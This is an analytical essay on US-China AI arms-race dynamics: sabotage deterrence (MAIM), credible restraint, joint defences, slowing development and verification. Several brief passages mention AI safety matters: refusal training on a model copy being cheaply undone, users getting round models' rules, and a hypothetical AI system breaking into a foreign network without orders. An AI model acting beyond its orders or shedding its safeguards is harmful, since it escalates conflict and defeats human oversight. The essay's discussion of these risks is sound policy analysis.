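If each state can see the other's ability, the effect depends on how close they are. States that are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope and the stronger one has room to be careful, but states that are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. In the most decisive race possible, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5. A leader only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

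Openness therefore raises the average risk only in highly decisive races between hostile states, and lowers it in less decisive races. This partly supports Gubrud, since a race between self-copying arms industries would be very decisive, and rivals who knew they were evenly matched would be under the greatest pressure. It also suggests that governments may not always be able to calm a race by showing each other what they have.

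The support is indirect, because states in the model can choose to be safer but cannot attack each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed research on whether real arms races lead to war and found mixed evidence. Michael Wallace found in 1979 and 1982 that war was more common after rapid arming, while Michael Horn found in 1987 that short bursts of arming did not raise the risk. Susan Sample found in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear arms races were not.

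## What could keep a growing gap from leading to conflict?

A government that fears its rival's growing lead has less reason to attack if the gap shrinks, if it believes the rival will not abuse its strength, or if it would gain little by striking first. Every proposal for keeping the peace relies on at least one of these conditions, but some promote one while undermining another. A missile shield, for example, makes a surprise attack on its owner less rewarding, but gives rivals more reason to doubt the owner's intentions.

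### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

During the Cold War, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without suffering one in return, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a similar standoff already exists in AI, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

They argue that a state that is behind has reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because the rival could either use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The leader could not easily prevent this. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in. A government that understands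 this should expect any bid for dominance to fail and therefore should not attempt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to maintain this standoff deliberately. They want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and they want inspectors to distinguish attempts at superintelligence from ordinary services for customers. They suggest that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They expect the standoff to buy time and do not intend it to last for decades.

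MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on MAIM has to threaten to attack first. The punishment is also much smaller. Suppose the leader gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if sabotage stops it, and sabotage works with probability p. The project is worth attempting as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × L

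so the threat deters the leader only if p is larger than G/(G + L). If dominance is worth 90 and losing the project costs 10, sabotage has to be more than 90 percent likely to work. If the punishment were a nuclear war that cost 1,000, a chance of just over 8 percent would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could also threaten things other than AI projects, which would raise L. But the leader might not believe such a threat, since carrying it out could start a much larger war.

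Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded in 2025 with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to identify what would have to change for the scheme to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues cite Abecassis and a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr for differing views on whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme.

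It would also be difficult for a state to know when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI companies automate their research gradually, and no single day marks the start of a bid for dominance. A state that acted too early would be attacking a commercial business, while one that waited too long might find that its rival already had a finished model.

If the threat worked, MAIM would stop the gap from becoming decisive. But it would not make the leader's intentions more believable, and it would give a state a reason to strike before its rival had protected its project.

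### Restraint by the leader

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026) object in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this ignores the possibility of earning trust. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI let it do so easily.

The main obstacle is the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a credible promise not to abuse a future advantage. The United States is now harmed by breaking its word because it needs allies and trading partners, but a state that could dominate the world would need them less. American intentions could also change, because voters can elect a new president and the prospect of overwhelming power might tempt even a cautious one.

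In Patell and Guest's simple model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain from dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 40. If the penalty is 10, the leader will break its promise once it is strong enough. If the penalty is 50, it will keep the promise, and its rival no longer needs to know whether it is aggressive. But if growth raises the value of dominance to 80, a penalty of 50 is no longer enough.

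Spending money to prove good intentions does not help in this model if the money is gone whatever the leader does later. An aggressive government would pay too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war until it is ready.

The table lists the main measures Patell and Guest discuss.

| Measure | What it would signal | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | Breaking the promise would damage America's reputation | Promises are cheap, and a dominant state might not care |
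| Officials with a record of restraint | Decision-makers respect other states' sovereignty | They may change their minds or lose their jobs |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI models follow | American AI would refuse to help destroy another state | Users find ways round such rules, and developers can rewrite them |
| A larger role for Congress in decisions to attack | A president would find it harder to act alone | A president might act secretly or claim an exception |
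| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | Congress would know about new AI-designed weapons | The new rules might suggest that such weapons are coming |
| AI chips held in another country as a deposit | The United States would lose the chips if it attacked | It might seize them back or no longer need them |
| Weapons that can fire only in defence | These weapons could not start a war | It might have other weapons or fool the sensors |
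| Automatic shutdown of important military systems after a first strike | An attack would weaken the attacker | It might build replacements without the shutdown mechanism |

Small details could make these measures useless. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about any significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An automated attack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

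Among the more promising ideas is for the United States to deposit chips in a third country. American companies could still use the chips over the internet, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its own rival. To prevent this, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time. The deposit would have to be permanent or last for a long fixed period, because otherwise an aggressive American government could wait until the chips were returned and then attack. The United States would also have to keep adding chips, since today's will be worth little in a few years.

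Defensive weapons would be easier to trust if their limits were simple. For example, a missile could be made to shut down when it crosses a certain border, which requires only tracking its location. It would be harder to make a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack, because that requires determining who started the war, and both sides would have reason to feed the weapon false information.

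Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. But there, stronger states were punishing a weaker one. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a mechanism against itself today.

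They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, which can still work despite the commitment problem. In the earlier example of a fast shift in power, the weaker state could expect 48 from fighting now and only 36 from waiting. Suppose the leader promises to leave it with 60. If the weaker state thinks there is an even chance that the leader will keep this promise, it can also expect 48 from waiting, so it no longer gains by going to war.

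A real rival would also be unsure whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, and whether the United States would be the one to get it. If China's government put the chance of each at 50 percent, and the chance that the United States would then use its advantage to destroy China as a state also at 50 percent, the overall chance of destruction would be one in eight. Measures that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage this way would halve the overall risk, and they would need to last only until China caught up.

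Restraint by the stronger state makes waiting safer for the weaker state, which then has less to gain by striking first, even though the gap between them is unchanged.

### Shared gains and joint defences

Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular manufacturing, expects AI to let states design and build complex systems quickly and in enormous numbers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that no state could then be confident of winning an arms race, because none could predict how fast AI would advance, what weapons its rival would invent, or how a war would go if AI on both sides kept adapting. He expects this uncertainty to last and to push governments towards cooperation.

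He wants rival states to prepare detailed plans for changing course late in the race but before a crisis, though he does not ask them to stop competing now. They would then build large defensive forces together and check each other's. He thinks this change would take years, or perhaps only months, because AI would speed up both planning and production.

Drexler argues that if states agreed to build many defensive weapons and few offensive ones, the defence could hold even if each defensive weapon were less effective than an offensive one. For example, if it takes four interceptors to stop one missile, a state with ten interceptors for every enemy missile would still be safe. Many people doubt that defence could work because attacking is often cheaper, but Drexler replies that this assumes both sides build similar amounts of offensive and defensive weapons.

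The weakness of this plan is that factories could rebuild a missile force quickly. In that example, a rival that secretly went back to building missiles would need 2.5 times as many to overwhelm the defence, which is 1.3 doublings. The defender would have 16 months to notice and respond if the rival's missile force doubled every year, but only 40 days if it doubled every month. The states would also have to build their defences at the same pace, since whichever finished a missile shield first could attack with less fear of retaliation.

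Drexler also expects growth to change what governments want, because a secure share of enormous gains would be worth more than a gamble on dominance. His argument depends on whether a government cares more about wealth or about relative strength. Suppose two states produce 60 and 40 units of output, and the total then grows from 100 to 1,000. If the weaker state receives 100 of that, it is 2.5 times as rich as before, but its share has fallen from 40 percent to 10, which leaves its army in a far worse position relative to its rival's.

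The weaker state would also have to trust the leader to keep paying. The leader could make the offer more believable by handing over things it could not easily take back, such as chips, robots or the AI models themselves. But many officials in the leading state would refuse because this would shrink the gap. Some proposals call for an international monopoly on advanced AI, modelled on the Baruch plan for atomic energy, which would remove the gap between states altogether. Rendall and colleagues expect these proposals to meet some of the same obstacles as the Baruch plan. They are more optimistic about joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed. It would raise the chance that whoever first deployed superintelligence knew how to control it.

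### Slowing the pace

If both sides slowed down equally, the gap in capability would shrink even if China stayed seven months behind. A seven-month lead makes the leader 2.2 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every six months, but only 1.5 times as capable when it doubles every year. Governments would also have more time to notice a dangerous change and respond to it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

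The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival may not do the same. According to Rendall and colleagues, opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, have cited the risk of losing ground to competitors. If the United States advanced at half of China's pace, its seven-month lead would last 14 months, and if it stopped, the lead would last seven. These figures assume that China could keep up its pace alone, but Chinese companies now learn a great deal by copying American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them as well.

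Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They expect each side to keep working in case the other is secretly doing the same. Even a well-enforced limit might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not track.

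Some conclude that the United States should first get further ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let it give up part of that lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence. They say it also assumes that the American government would use the extra time for safety, and they see little sign so far that the government is interested in doing so.

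A lead large enough for one side to slow down safely also gives the other side more to fear. With a two-year lead and a one-year doubling time, the United States could pause for a year and still be ahead, but before the pause China would face a rival four times as capable. With a two-month lead, China would have much less to fear, but the United States could hardly pause without losing its lead. Chip export controls involve the same trade-off. Generous and colleagues warn that a gap of only several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

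Reliable inspection could ease this dilemma by letting the leader show that it had paused and its rival show that it was not using the pause to overtake.

### What inspectors could check

Large objects are much easier to verify than software or the capacity to build something later.

| What needs checking | How a rival could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, electricity use | What the computers are doing |
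| AI chips | Sales records, cameras, visits, location signals | Chips that someone made or smuggled in secret |
| Factories | Satellite pictures, inspectors at the gates | How quickly they could switch to weapons |
| Deployed missiles, ships and aircraft | Satellite pictures, counts at bases | How good their software is |
| AI models | Tests that both sides agree on | Hidden models and later changes |

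A trusted computer could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. Several measurements from different places can show which country the chip is in. Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining this with licences for every chip sale and tamper-evident cameras in data centres.

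A rival can know where a state's chips are without knowing what they are used for. Patell and Guest explain that the rival would need to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. Even if a known model passed a test, the result would not be reliable for long, because anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

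Inspectors would also learn secrets that help them build better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules. They call this speculative. Both governments would first have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, shows that rival states can use inspections to verify each other's disarmament. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work.

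The inspectors even found a way to tell banned activity from permitted activity. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for almost 13 years, measuring large shipments as they left and X-raying missile containers. Soviet inspectors did the same kind of work at a plant in Utah.

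The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear material in its warheads, and its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Inspectors at Votkinsk looked for one type of very large object at one factory. A similar system could work for the few factories that make advanced AI chips, but it would be far harder to apply to thousands of automated factories that could make tractors one week and drones the next. Gubrud worried about this spare capacity, which a treaty that counted only finished weapons would not cover.

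### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had accepted the American government's term for the technology, "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported.

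On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi's next meeting, due the following week in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

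The measures Bessent described could make war by misjudgement less likely. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network without orders, for example, a quick warning might stop China from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after struggling to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban missile crisis. The measures would not shrink the gap, however, because they put no limit on computing power, the pace of development or weapons.

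Such a channel helps only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Shared testing methods might be more useful in the long run, because the two governments would need to agree on how to measure a model before they could verify any limit on it.

Generous and colleagues recommend that states also agree on when AI infrastructure is a legitimate target. They ask whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets if armed forces relied on their systems, and how seriously a state would take an attack on its data centres. Without such an agreement, one government might sabotage a data centre as a limited warning, and the other might treat the sabotage as the start of a war.
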